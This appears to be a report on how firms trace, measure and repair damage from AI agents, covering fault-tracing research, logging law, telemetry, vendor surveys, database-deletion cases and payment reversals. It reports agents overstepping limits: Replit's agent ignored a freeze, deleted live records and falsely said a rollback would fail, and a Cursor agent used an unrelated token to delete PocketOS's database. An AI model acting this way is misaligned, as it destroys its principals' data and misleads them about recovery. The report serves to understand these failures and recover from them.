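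*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures from three existing agent systems, with full records of what each component received and produced. The best method that used only these records found the exact step at fault in 30.3% of cases. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised this to 33.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the rate fell to 17%.

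| Test | Failures | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Pu, complete logs | 216, planted | 97.2% |
| Wang | 550, planted | 94.9% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When Pro | 300, planted | 80.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 184, arising without planted faults | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220, arising without planted faults | 33.3% |

The tests differ in models and tasks, but tracing clearly works better on planted faults than on ordinary ones. Using newer models doesn't by itself eliminate the difference. When Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of Chen and colleagues' failures, with long inputs shortened, step accuracy was 9.6–24.3%.

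Failures are hard to trace partly because they may have no single cause. When Chen and colleagues' experts first tried to identify the decisive step, their agreement score was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers also define the decisive step differently. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task, while Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if it was supposed to catch that error and didn't. If an agent issues a wrong refund, the cause might be a bad rule in the prompt under the first definition and the policy check that let the payment through under the second, and the retailer should probably fix both.

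These methods also start from a run already known to have failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that agents can fail silently, as the retailer's did. Tracing could help explain these failures after the policy check had found them. Even then, the retailer would learn more from comparing the 15 cases with one another and with the changes in the new version than from one automated verdict. If it reruns any of the cases, it should use test payments.

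### Logging duties and privacy

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use. It doesn't require a hiring agent's log, for example, to include the identifier of a record the agent changed in another system.

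Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the text of the EU AI Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both duties apply unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Both have been postponed along with the Act's other high-risk duties.

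Technical standards may add detail. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and its European counterpart was open for comment. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and which ones help an organisation monitor its system.

Complete logs create a risk because they collect customers' messages, addresses and complaints in one place. OpenTelemetry recommends that firms with sensitive data or large volumes store the content separately and put only a reference to it in the trace, so that different people can have access to each. The retailer could keep the full messages in a restricted store, and keep the version, order number, amount, cited rule, approval and shared key for longer than the messages.

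The reduced record still contains order numbers, which identify customers to anyone with access to the order database, so the retailer can't keep it indefinitely. The retailer also needs the messages to find out what the agent promised. If it audits refunds every three months but deletes messages after 30 days, it won't be able to check most of the refunds.

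## Telemetry and surveys on irreversible actions and withdrawn agents

The retailer's logs cover only its own agent, so they don't show how often agents elsewhere take irreversible actions or how often firms withdraw agents. The evidence on irreversible actions is telemetry, the usage data that a software provider collects from its customers' systems. The evidence on withdrawn agents comes from surveys, and companies that sell related products paid for most of these.

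### How Anthropic counted irreversible actions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API that other firms' software uses to access Anthropic's model, Claude. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Across the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval.

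Claude itself classified each call, using the system prompt and the surrounding conversation. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for instance when a user's message was only material for the agent to analyse. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

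The classification also depends on what was visible in the call. If a firm holds every refund for a day or has an employee review it afterwards, Claude may have seen no sign of that. The researchers could not tell live actions from tests, and they suspect that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations.

In the sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. The headline figures don't show how many of these 8,000 had a human involved. About 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement, and in principle those could include all of the 8,000 or none of them.

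### Why 0.8% says little about refund agents

Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up at most a few percent. A coding agent mostly reads and edits files, and its user can usually restore an earlier copy. If customer service accounted for 3% of the sample, or 30,000 calls, and one in ten of those was irreversible, that would be 3,000 of the 8,000 irreversible calls. The overall figure of 0.8% is therefore compatible with a rate of 10% in customer service.

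Counting calls rather than tasks also makes irreversible actions look rarer. If the retailer's agent makes ten calls per contact and the last one always sends an email, only 10% of its calls are irreversible, but every customer receives an email the retailer can't take back. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents agents that make many calls in a row, such as those that edit files repeatedly.

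An action's share of tool calls also doesn't measure its share of the harm. At ten calls per contact, the retailer's faulty version made 3,000 calls in its 300 contacts. The 15 wrong refunds and the 15 emails confirming them were 1% of those calls and caused nearly all the harm. Some of the harm may not involve a tool call. An agent can promise a customer 60 days to return an order just by writing a chat reply, which a count of tool calls would miss.

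Some irreversible actions are harmless. Claude scored each call's risk from 1 to 10. A group of calls that sent automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, while calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Looking up a record doesn't change the database, but disclosing it to the wrong person can't be undone.

The study's figures on stopping agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, most often to correct it or supply missing technical context. These users were watching one agent work and stopped a single run. An employee can't watch a refund agent that way when it handles 500 contacts an hour.

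Anthropic planned to extend the analysis. It has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but that study covers only coding and doesn't update the 0.8% figure.

### Sinch's survey of withdrawn agents

Sinch sells the infrastructure that firms use to send texts, emails and other messages to their customers. It reported in *The AI Production Paradox* (May 2026) that 74% of organisations with a live customer communications agent had shut one down or rolled one back.

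The January 2026 survey covered 2,527 managers and executives in ten countries. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel supplied the respondents, who all worked at firms with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch excluded firms that had no plans to use AI in customer communications. About 62% of respondents, or roughly 1,570 people, had a live agent, and 74% of that group is about 1,160 people, or 46% of everyone surveyed. Sinch therefore overstates the result when it writes of "nearly three in four enterprises".

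According to Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), the survey asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The retailer would answer yes because it switched back one version after six hours, and so would a firm that closed its agent for good after leaking thousands of addresses. The question excludes rollbacks for other reasons, such as slow replies or high costs, so the share of firms that have ever reverted an agent could be higher than 74%.

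The most common reason for withdrawing an agent was exposure of customers' data, at 31%, followed by hallucination or risk to the brand at 22% and lack of auditability at 16%. These are shares of all firms with a live agent. Among firms that had withdrawn one, the shares are about 42%, 30% and 22%. Each respondent seems to have given one answer, since the answers add up to about 100%, so a firm with several rollbacks would have had to choose one reason. None of the named reasons clearly covers a wrong action, so the retailer would have had to report its refunds as hallucination or "other".

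In Sinch's May findings, 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026) puts the figure for technical leaders at 78% and suggests that business leaders are less likely to know about a rollback. This is plausible, especially if the rollback lasted only an hour. Technical staff may also count small reversions that a marketing director wouldn't call a rollback.

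### What 74% implies about each release

A firm that releases many versions has many chances to withdraw one. If each release has the same independent probability *q* of ending in a rollback, the probability that a firm has had at least one rollback after *n* releases is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The table shows which values of *q* would produce Sinch's 74% if every firm had made the same number of releases.

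| Releases per firm | Chance that a given release ends in a rollback |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 200 | 0.7% |

Real firms release at different rates, and some releases are riskier than others. Even so, the same survey result could come from agents that usually fail or agents that rarely do, so the retailer can't use it to estimate how likely its next version is to need a rollback.

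### Why firms with mature guardrails report more rollbacks

Among firms that described their guardrails as fully mature, 81% had withdrawn an agent. Sinch thinks the most likely explanation is that these firms detect faults that others miss. A firm that never audited its refunds could have had the same fault as the retailer without noticing, and truthfully answered that it had never rolled anything back.

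Larger deployments could produce the same result. Under the formula above, if every release were equally risky, a firm with only about 23% more releases than the average firm would reach 81% instead of 74%. Firms with mature guardrails may also roll back more readily. A firm that can restore an old version in five minutes will probably do so for faults that another firm would tolerate until the next release.

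The survey also doesn't show whether a firm's guardrails came before or after it withdrew an agent. Firms reported whether they had *ever* withdrawn an agent, but described their current guardrails. Some may have built good guardrails because an earlier agent leaked data.

Respondents also rated the maturity of their own guardrails. In healthcare, 36% of top executives called their guardrails fully mature, compared with 18% of directors and managers. If the people who know most about rollbacks also tend to rate their guardrails highly, reported rollbacks and guardrail maturity will be correlated even where the guardrails make no difference. Several of these explanations could be true at once. To separate them, a survey would need to record the number of releases at each firm, the date of each rollback and how each fault was discovered.

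Sinch's interpretation is inconsistent. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, argues that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less. But IT Pro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* also quotes him as saying that higher rollback rates "reflect better monitoring and control, not weaker performance". If the second statement is right, the 81% is not evidence that governance fails.

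Sinch blames the rollbacks on communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. But Sinch also found that 75% of the confident leaders had experienced a rollback, almost the same as the overall rate. The correlation is therefore not evidence that better infrastructure would reduce rollbacks.

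### Dataiku's survey of British firms

Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, published a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries in September 2026. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 53% of the British CIOs had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. Only 49% of the British CIOs could provide an audit trail of what an agent had done. Within about a week, Dataiku launched a product for tracking agents, according to Sugue's *Dataiku launches cross-platform AI agent management tool* (2026).

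The British sample was probably small. An earlier Harris Poll survey for Dataiku included 75 British CIOs out of 600, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If the September survey included about as many, the 53% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The difference from 31% is probably still too large to be chance, but the true figure could be above or below half.

Policy breaches also differ from rollbacks, and Sinch's results on rollbacks give a very different impression of Britain. In its European edition, Sinch calls the UK the most stable market in the region because 38% of British leaders reported no rollbacks. British firms might have many breaches but seldom withdraw an agent over them. The two surveys also covered different respondents and different kinds of agents, which could fully explain the difference in results.

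In Dataiku's most worrying figure, 68% of the British CIOs said they would need more than 24 hours to detect a malicious agent. This is their own estimate, and it covers only the time to detect the agent, not to stop it. If the retailer took 24 hours to notice its faulty version, it would pay 60 wrong refunds instead of 15.

In another Dataiku survey, reported in Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments*, 74% of data leaders said they would return to processes run by people if AI errors exceeded 6%. The retailer's faulty version made wrong refunds in 5% of contacts, so it would have stayed in use under that rule. If the same limit applied to every kind of error, an agent could also disclose the addresses of 5% of customers and stay in use.

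### How much the results depend on the question

Other surveys report rates from almost zero to almost 100%. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 decision-makers with support from Rubrik, a data backup and security company. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reports figures from the business software company ServiceNow. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, covers a survey by the research firm EMA. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked about agents' permissions. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, hired a polling company to survey 1,501 IT decision-makers at firms that already used AI. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, describes a study by BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification.

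| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise | A disruptive incident involving an agent | 98% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agents that never exceed their intended permissions | 8% |
| ServiceNow, in Kelly | An "agentic security incident" in the past year, UK firms | 88% |
| BSI, in Mills | An AI failure of any kind in the past year | 75% |
| Sinch | A live agent withdrawn at any time after a governance failure | 74% |
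| EMA, in Mascellino | An agent acting beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Dataiku, in The News International | An agent breaking policy and affecting the business or customers | 31%, or 53% in the UK |
| Jitterbit | A failed AI project or a negative return | 2.5% |

The highest rate comes from a survey supported by a seller of data recovery, and the lowest from a seller of automation. Sponsors can influence results through their choice of questions, even when every answer is truthful. For example, an agent that once opened a file it didn't need has acted beyond its scope, but its project may still be profitable. A firm with such an agent could truthfully appear both in the 65% and in the 97.5% that told Jitterbit they had no failures.

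Of these surveys, only Sinch's measures withdrawals. The others count incidents or failures, after which a firm may correct a record and leave the agent running.

### Numbers that nobody has published

BSI's study comes closest to an independent check on whether firms are ready to stop an agent. Fewer than half of the businesses studied had a formal process for managing incidents. But having a formal process is weak evidence that a firm can stop an agent, since in Khan's tests some frameworks reported a cancelled run as stopped while its tools kept running. A better survey would ask when the firm last rehearsed stopping an agent, and how many of the agent's actions took effect after the stop.

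Neither Anthropic's telemetry nor the Sinch and Dataiku surveys give the number of rollbacks per deployment, the time it takes to stop an agent, or the share of its effects that firms later repair. When Sinch asked about consequences, 35% of respondents named extra work for support staff as the main one, but that figure doesn't show how many customers received a correction or how much money was recovered.

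A firm can work out all three from its own records. If version 12 was the first that the retailer withdrew, its rollback rate is one in 12 releases. The time to stop is six hours if the retailer counts only how long the faulty version ran, but longer if it counts until Friday, when the note that version left in memory stopped causing wrong refunds. For repairs, the retailer would list the 25 wrong refunds and the 14 customers who received only a wrong promise, then record what it did about each. It should count money it chose not to pursue separately from money it tried and failed to recover.

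## Cases of business records destroyed and restored

Surveys rarely describe how firms recovered records that an agent had damaged, but two cases are well documented, one at the coding platform Replit in July 2025 and one at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. In each, a coding agent deleted a live business database, and the customer believed the data was gone before recovering it.

### Replit, July 2025

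Replit's agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with it and had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported that the agent still ran commands that wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but none of them limited what the agent's commands could reach. Lemkin's team also hadn't realised that the preview and live versions of the application used the same database.

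The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin repeated this publicly. But Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that covered database changes as well as code. Lemkin tried one and got the data back. A customer who trusted the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand, or let the last good copy expire. It is safer to ask the host which copies exist. The customer should also save the agent's conversation before rolling back, because Replit's rollback reversed the conversation too.

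Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development and production databases, improve rollback and add a planning mode in which the agent can only discuss changes. According to Analytics India Magazine, Replit would also make its agents consult internal documentation, which might have prevented the wrong advice. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Lemkin would receive compensation. Separating the databases is the most important change because it works even when an agent ignores its instructions. Applications published on Replit now have their own production database.

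### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder described the deletion in a post on X. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. It then took these steps:

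1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It guessed that this would affect only the test copy.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

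The volume, which was deleted in nine seconds, held both the live database and Railway's backups of it. PocketOS's newest other backup was three months old. Even after that backup was restored, customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for Railway, replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that this option wasn't obvious when creating a token. Those limits mostly control where a token works rather than what it can do there, so a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database, though one limited to staging could not have. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reported that Crane later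 accepted part of the blame, telling a critic that PocketOS's mistake was keeping a production key on its computer.

Accounts also differ on the date of the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, implies that it happened on Saturday 25 April, the day Crane's post appeared. But Crane wrote that it had happened the previous afternoon, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also dates it to 24 April.

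The larger disagreement is over how much PocketOS lost. Crane wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion that three months of bookings were gone. By Sunday, Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all of it back, while PC Gamer reports only that Railway recovered a more recent backup, which could still have left a small gap. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists significant data loss and omits the recovery. Most likely, three months of bookings were missing for about two days and PocketOS permanently lost little or nothing.

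Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane made contact. Crane said that Cooper acted as soon as he found out, but Crane's original post quotes a reply from Cooper on the day of the deletion. In either case, PocketOS spent most of those two days waiting for someone who knew which copies existed and could use them.

Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen, so Crane had good reason to think they were gone.

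Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), wrote in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same kind of request, and asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. If those backups covered every volume, as Abdelwahab's description implies, Railway might have been able to recover this data too.

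At the time, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested on its website, but not one requested by software. It now waits in both cases and also delays deleting the backups.

### Later incidents and mistaken ones

In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes the incident, based on the developer's Reddit post. The agent was using a tool that compares two versions of a database's structure. The tool first empties a scratch database, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. This reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared because the tool rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that didn't include them.

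The agent noticed the damage, stopped and told the developer. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the rest from other sources. A rule against deletion commands might not have helped, since the agent had asked for a comparison rather than a deletion.

Other reports concern people's own files. They include TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, about a developer's work, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

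Sometimes people blame an AI agent for a loss it didn't cause. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an agent had deleted a finished season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, but no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the season again, which delayed it until 2027.

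In May, siriuswitje (2026) accused Railway's own agent of swapping a database for an empty one (*AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). A reply in the support thread said that the data was still there and that an outage had corrupted the database's log.

Published cases don't show how often agents destroy records. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate would also require the number of agents in use, and Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data security. Publicity also depends on more than the size of the loss. Crane's post drew over 6.8 million views, while antjanlaban's thread drew one reply. Firms have little reason to report a table they restored in ten minutes and may prefer not to disclose a permanent loss, so published cases don't show how often recovery succeeds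 either. Few of them involve wrong edits, probably because a missing database is much easier to notice than a wrong value in an existing one.

### Choosing how to restore

A firm should set two limits before it chooses a method. The recovery point objective is the longest stretch of recent work the firm can accept losing. The recovery time objective is the longest it can manage without the records.

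Suppose the retailer copies its database every midnight and an agent deletes it at 6 p.m. The restored copy lacks the last 18 hours of changes. At 500 contacts an hour, that is 9,000 contacts. If the retailer can tolerate losing only five minutes of changes, it needs a method that saves them continuously.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backup under separate credentials | The firm keeps a copy in an account that the agent's tokens can't enter | Changes since the last copy are missing |
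| Point-in-time recovery | The database restores a full copy, then replays its log of later changes up to a chosen moment | Valid changes after that moment disappear too |
| Soft deletion | The system hides the data and erases it only after a delay | It doesn't help with wrong edits, or once the delay is over |
| Version history | The system keeps each earlier version of a record | The history goes too if it is in a database that someone deletes |
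| Field-level reversal | Someone restores one value and leaves the rest of the record alone | It requires the old value and knowledge of which field is wrong |

A backup is independent if the most powerful token the agent could find cannot delete it. At PocketOS, that token could delete the copies in the volume but not the disaster backups. Vanlightly recommends read-only backups for the same reason.

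Point-in-time recovery works well for a deletion because there is one obvious moment to return to. If the agent deleted the database at 10:42:07, the firm restores it as it was at 10:42:06. But the restoration can hide good data. On Replit, restoring a backup switches the whole database to the older contents. The newer contents still exist, but the customer needs help from Replit's support staff to get them back. Replit therefore asks the customer to type "restore" before restoring a backup.

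Soft deletion helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Railway's 48-hour delay starts when the request arrives, as Abdelwahab explains in another post. After a request on Friday afternoon, the delay would end on Sunday afternoon, so an office that closes at weekends could miss the whole period.

The protection also has to be at the level where the damage happens. The support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* mentions no agent. Its poster, docrocket-mad, had lost a business's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database, and asked Railway for the same recovery PocketOS got. According to the accepted answer, Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, but this volume was intact and Railway couldn't reverse a command run inside it. The customer had saved the database's files before any restart and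 was trying to rebuild the records from the change log.

### Why wrong edits are harder to repair

The retailer's faulty agent edited 15 records and deleted none. Suppose each edit changed two fields, setting the order's status to "refunded" and its return eligibility to "yes". A wrong "yes" looks the same as a correct one, and backups made after the edit contain the wrong value too. If the retailer keeps backups for 30 days and finds the error after three months, every backup it still has contains the error.

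Even with a good backup, the retailer shouldn't restore the whole database. Restoring it to the start of the six-hour fault would correct the 15 records but also erase changes from the other 2,985 contacts in that period and all changes since. The database would no longer show that the $1,200 had been paid, and the agent might refund the same orders again.

The retailer should instead restore only the individual fields that are false. Here, only the eligibility field needs correcting. "Refunded" should stay until the money comes back, because the refund did happen, even though it was a mistake.

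Staff have since updated three of the 15 records. For each field, the retailer can compare the current value with the one the agent wrote. If they match, the retailer can restore the value from before the agent's edit. If they differ, someone has changed the field again, and an employee should look at it.

| Records | What staff have done since | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Nothing | Set eligibility back to "no" |
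| 1 | Entered a new delivery address | Set eligibility back to "no" and keep the address |
| 1 | Corrected the eligibility themselves | Leave the record alone |
| 1 | Approved a free replacement because the customer looked eligible | Set eligibility back to "no" and ask an employee about the replacement |

Comparing whole records would flag all three updated ones for review, although the new address is unrelated to the fault. Comparing fields handles the address automatically but misses the replacement, because the eligibility field still has the agent's value and the approval is in a different field. The retailer has to use its action trail to link the approval to the eligibility value. The rule can also overwrite a good decision. If an employee checked the case and deliberately kept "yes" as a favour to the customer, *c* still equals *b*, and only a history of who saved the record would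 show that the employee had chosen the value.

### Re-running only what the fault affected

Researchers who study computer intrusions have worked on a similar problem. After an attack on a website, its operator wants to remove the attacker's changes and keep everyone else's. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, a system that does this.

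During normal use, Warp records each page request, the database queries it caused and what the user did in the browser. It also keeps old versions of database rows, marked with the times at which each was current. To repair the site, it does the following:

1. The operator identifies an action to cancel, or supplies a fix for the security hole. With a fix, Warp re-runs past requests that used the faulty code, so nobody has to find the attack first.
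2. Warp returns the rows that the bad action changed to their earlier versions.
3. It finds later queries that could have read or changed those rows and runs them again.
4. If a query now gives a different result, Warp re-runs the page that used it and follows any new changes in the same way. If the result is the same, it goes no further along that path.
5. If it can't replay what a user did, because the page has changed too much, it saves the conflict for that user to settle.

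Unlike Brown and Patterson's email server, which replayed everything since its snapshot, Warp replays only what depends on the change, and the site can stay open during the replay. On the wiki software MediaWiki, Warp's recording reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24–27% and used 2–3.2 GB of storage a day.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier system that applied the idea to a whole computer. It also avoided re-running steps whose inputs were unchanged, but its recording slowed the computer more, adding 35–127% to running times.

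If the retailer had such a system, it could cancel the 15 edits and leave most of the 3,000 contacts alone. The employee's new address would remain. The system would flag the replacement as a conflict, because the employee approved it after seeing "yes" and software can't replay that person's judgement.

Agents make this harder, because a re-run agent may choose different steps or issue a second refund. The retailer would do better to undo the faulty agent's edits without re-running the agent, and replay the later steps of ordinary software with payments and emails switched off. Warp's tests used attacks on websites, so how well the method would work with agents is unknown.

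A retailer with 500 contacts an hour could easily handle the extra computing. Recording what employees do in their browsers is a bigger obstacle because it raises privacy questions and has to start before the fault occurs.

### Atlassian's 14-day restoration

Selective repair can be very slow when a firm hasn't practised it on a large scale. In April 2022, Atlassian, which sells software for tracking work, deleted 883 customer sites by mistake. No AI was involved. According to its *Post-Incident Review on the Atlassian April 2022 outage*, one team asked another to remove an old app from these sites but gave it the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The deletion system accepted both kinds of identifier without a warning. The script was set to delete permanently and ran for 23 minutes.

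The sites belonged to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get them back. Atlassian had good backups, and most customers lost no more than a few minutes of data. But the deleted sites shared databases with sites still in use, so restoring whole databases would have erased other customers' new work. Atlassian knew how to extract one customer's data from a backup, but had no automated way to do this for hundreds.

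Atlassian's first restoration method created a new site for each customer and took about 48 hours per site, partly because staff had to reconnect other products and apps to the new identifiers. A second method kept the old identifiers and took about 12 hours. The deletion had also removed customers' contact details, which made it harder for Atlassian to reach them and for them to open support requests.

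The retailer's repair time would grow in a similar way. If each record takes an employee 20 minutes, repairing the 15 records takes five hours, and repairing 1,500 takes 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks for one person. A useful rehearsal would therefore involve repairing a hundred records that contain other people's later edits, in a live copy of the database, and timing the work.

### Copies in other systems

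Restoring the main database can leave it inconsistent with systems that weren't restored. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks, though the later recovery probably shortened the work.

The copies were also useful during the outage, when Crane's team rebuilt bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Any booking that a rental firm entered over the weekend existed only in the temporary database, so someone had to move it into the recovered one or lose it. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes this work.

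For the retailer, the wrong "yes" may reach a billing system, a sales report and a delivery partner before anyone corrects it, and each needs a different repair. Billing may have to reopen an account. The analytics team can recalculate the report, but a manager may already have changed the returns budget because of it. The delivery partner has to agree to change its own records.

The correction can fail to reach these copies even when the systems are connected. Many analytics systems save time by copying only records with a new "last modified" date. If the repair restores the old date along with the old value, the analytics system skips the record and keeps the error. The retailer should save the correction as a new change, dated when it is made. For append-only logs, Vanlightly similarly recommends leaving the wrong entry in place and publishing a corrected one that other systems can read.

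In *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services*, Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013) extended Warp's approach to services run by different organisations. Each service repairs its own records, then sends repair messages to the services it had contacted to cancel or replace its earlier requests. If a service is offline, the message waits. Each service controls which repairs it accepts, since an attacker could otherwise use false repair messages to rewrite its records.

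This requires every partner to run compatible software and keep the necessary history. If they don't, the retailer can send each partner a list of the 15 order numbers with the old and corrected values, and ask it to confirm what it changed and say whether it had already acted on the wrong value. If the delivery partner has already shipped the free replacement, correcting its database won't bring the parcel back.

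## Cases and rulings on refunds, promises and messages already delivered

A firm can rewrite its own records, but a mistaken refund is already in the customer's bank account and the confirmation email is in their inbox. Before trying to take either back, the firm needs to know whether it can, whether the law allows it, and whether it is worth doing. The answers can differ. In 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine easily reversed 13 mistaken trades on its own platform, but Singapore's courts held that doing so broke its contract. In 2026 a Toronto car dealership withdrew a chatbot's offer, probably lawfully, then reinstated it after a broadcaster contacted the dealership.

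### When a payment can still be stopped

When a customer pays by card, their bank first authorises the amount and sets it aside. The shop later submits the sale for collection, often in a daily batch, and the banks then move the money. Before submitting the sale, the shop can usually void it, and no money moves. After that, the shop has to issue a refund, which is a separate payment back to the customer.

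The payment provider sends the refund through the card network, and the customer's bank adds it to the account, often several days later. The retailer can cancel the refund only while the provider is still holding it, and some providers send refunds almost at once. A refund may therefore pass its commit point before the customer can see it. After that point, the retailer usually has to ask the customer to pay the money back. If it charges the card again without permission, the customer can dispute the charge.

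Many American firms pay by ACH, a network that moves bank transfers in batches. A firm may be able to remove a payment before its bank sends the batch. After that, it can send a reversal, but *ACH Reversals*, a guide from the payments company Increase, explains that a reversal is just another transfer, which the customer's bank can return.

*Reversals and Enforcement*, by Nacha, which writes the ACH network's rules, limits reversals to certain errors: a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, some wrong dates, and some payments to departing employees. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of the original settlement and be for the same amount as the original payment. A firm that paid $800 instead of $80 therefore has to reverse the whole $800 and then pay $80.

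The retailer's 15 wrong refunds probably don't qualify for reversal, because they went to the intended customers in the intended amounts and the mistake was the decision to pay. If a lost acknowledgement had made the agent pay someone twice, the second payment would have qualified as a duplicate. If the retailer reverses the refunds anyway, a customer can object, and the customer's bank then has about 60 days to return the reversal. Improper reversals can also bring fines, which can reach $500,000 for wilful or reckless misuse involving at least 500 payments. The risk of such fines is a good reason not to let an agent send reversals unchecked.

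Even a permitted reversal can fail. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the recipient's bank doesn't have to process it, and may return it if the account doesn't have enough money. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) discusses a firm that paid someone twice and had its reversal returned for lack of funds. The firm could try again within the same five days. It also had to make a reasonable attempt to notify the recipient by the day the reversal settled.

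For other mistakes, the firm's bank can ask the recipient's bank to send the money back. Since April 2025, a rule described in Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024) has required the recipient's bank to report the status of such a request within ten banking days, though the rule does not require the bank to return the money.

| Payment | When the retailer can still cancel | What it can do afterwards |
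|---|---|---|
| Card sale | Before it submits the sale for collection | Issue a refund |
| Card refund | While the provider still holds it | Ask the customer to repay |
| ACH transfer | Before its bank sends the batch | Reverse a listed error within five banking days, or request a return |
| US wire or instant payment | Before the bank carries it out | Usually only request a return |

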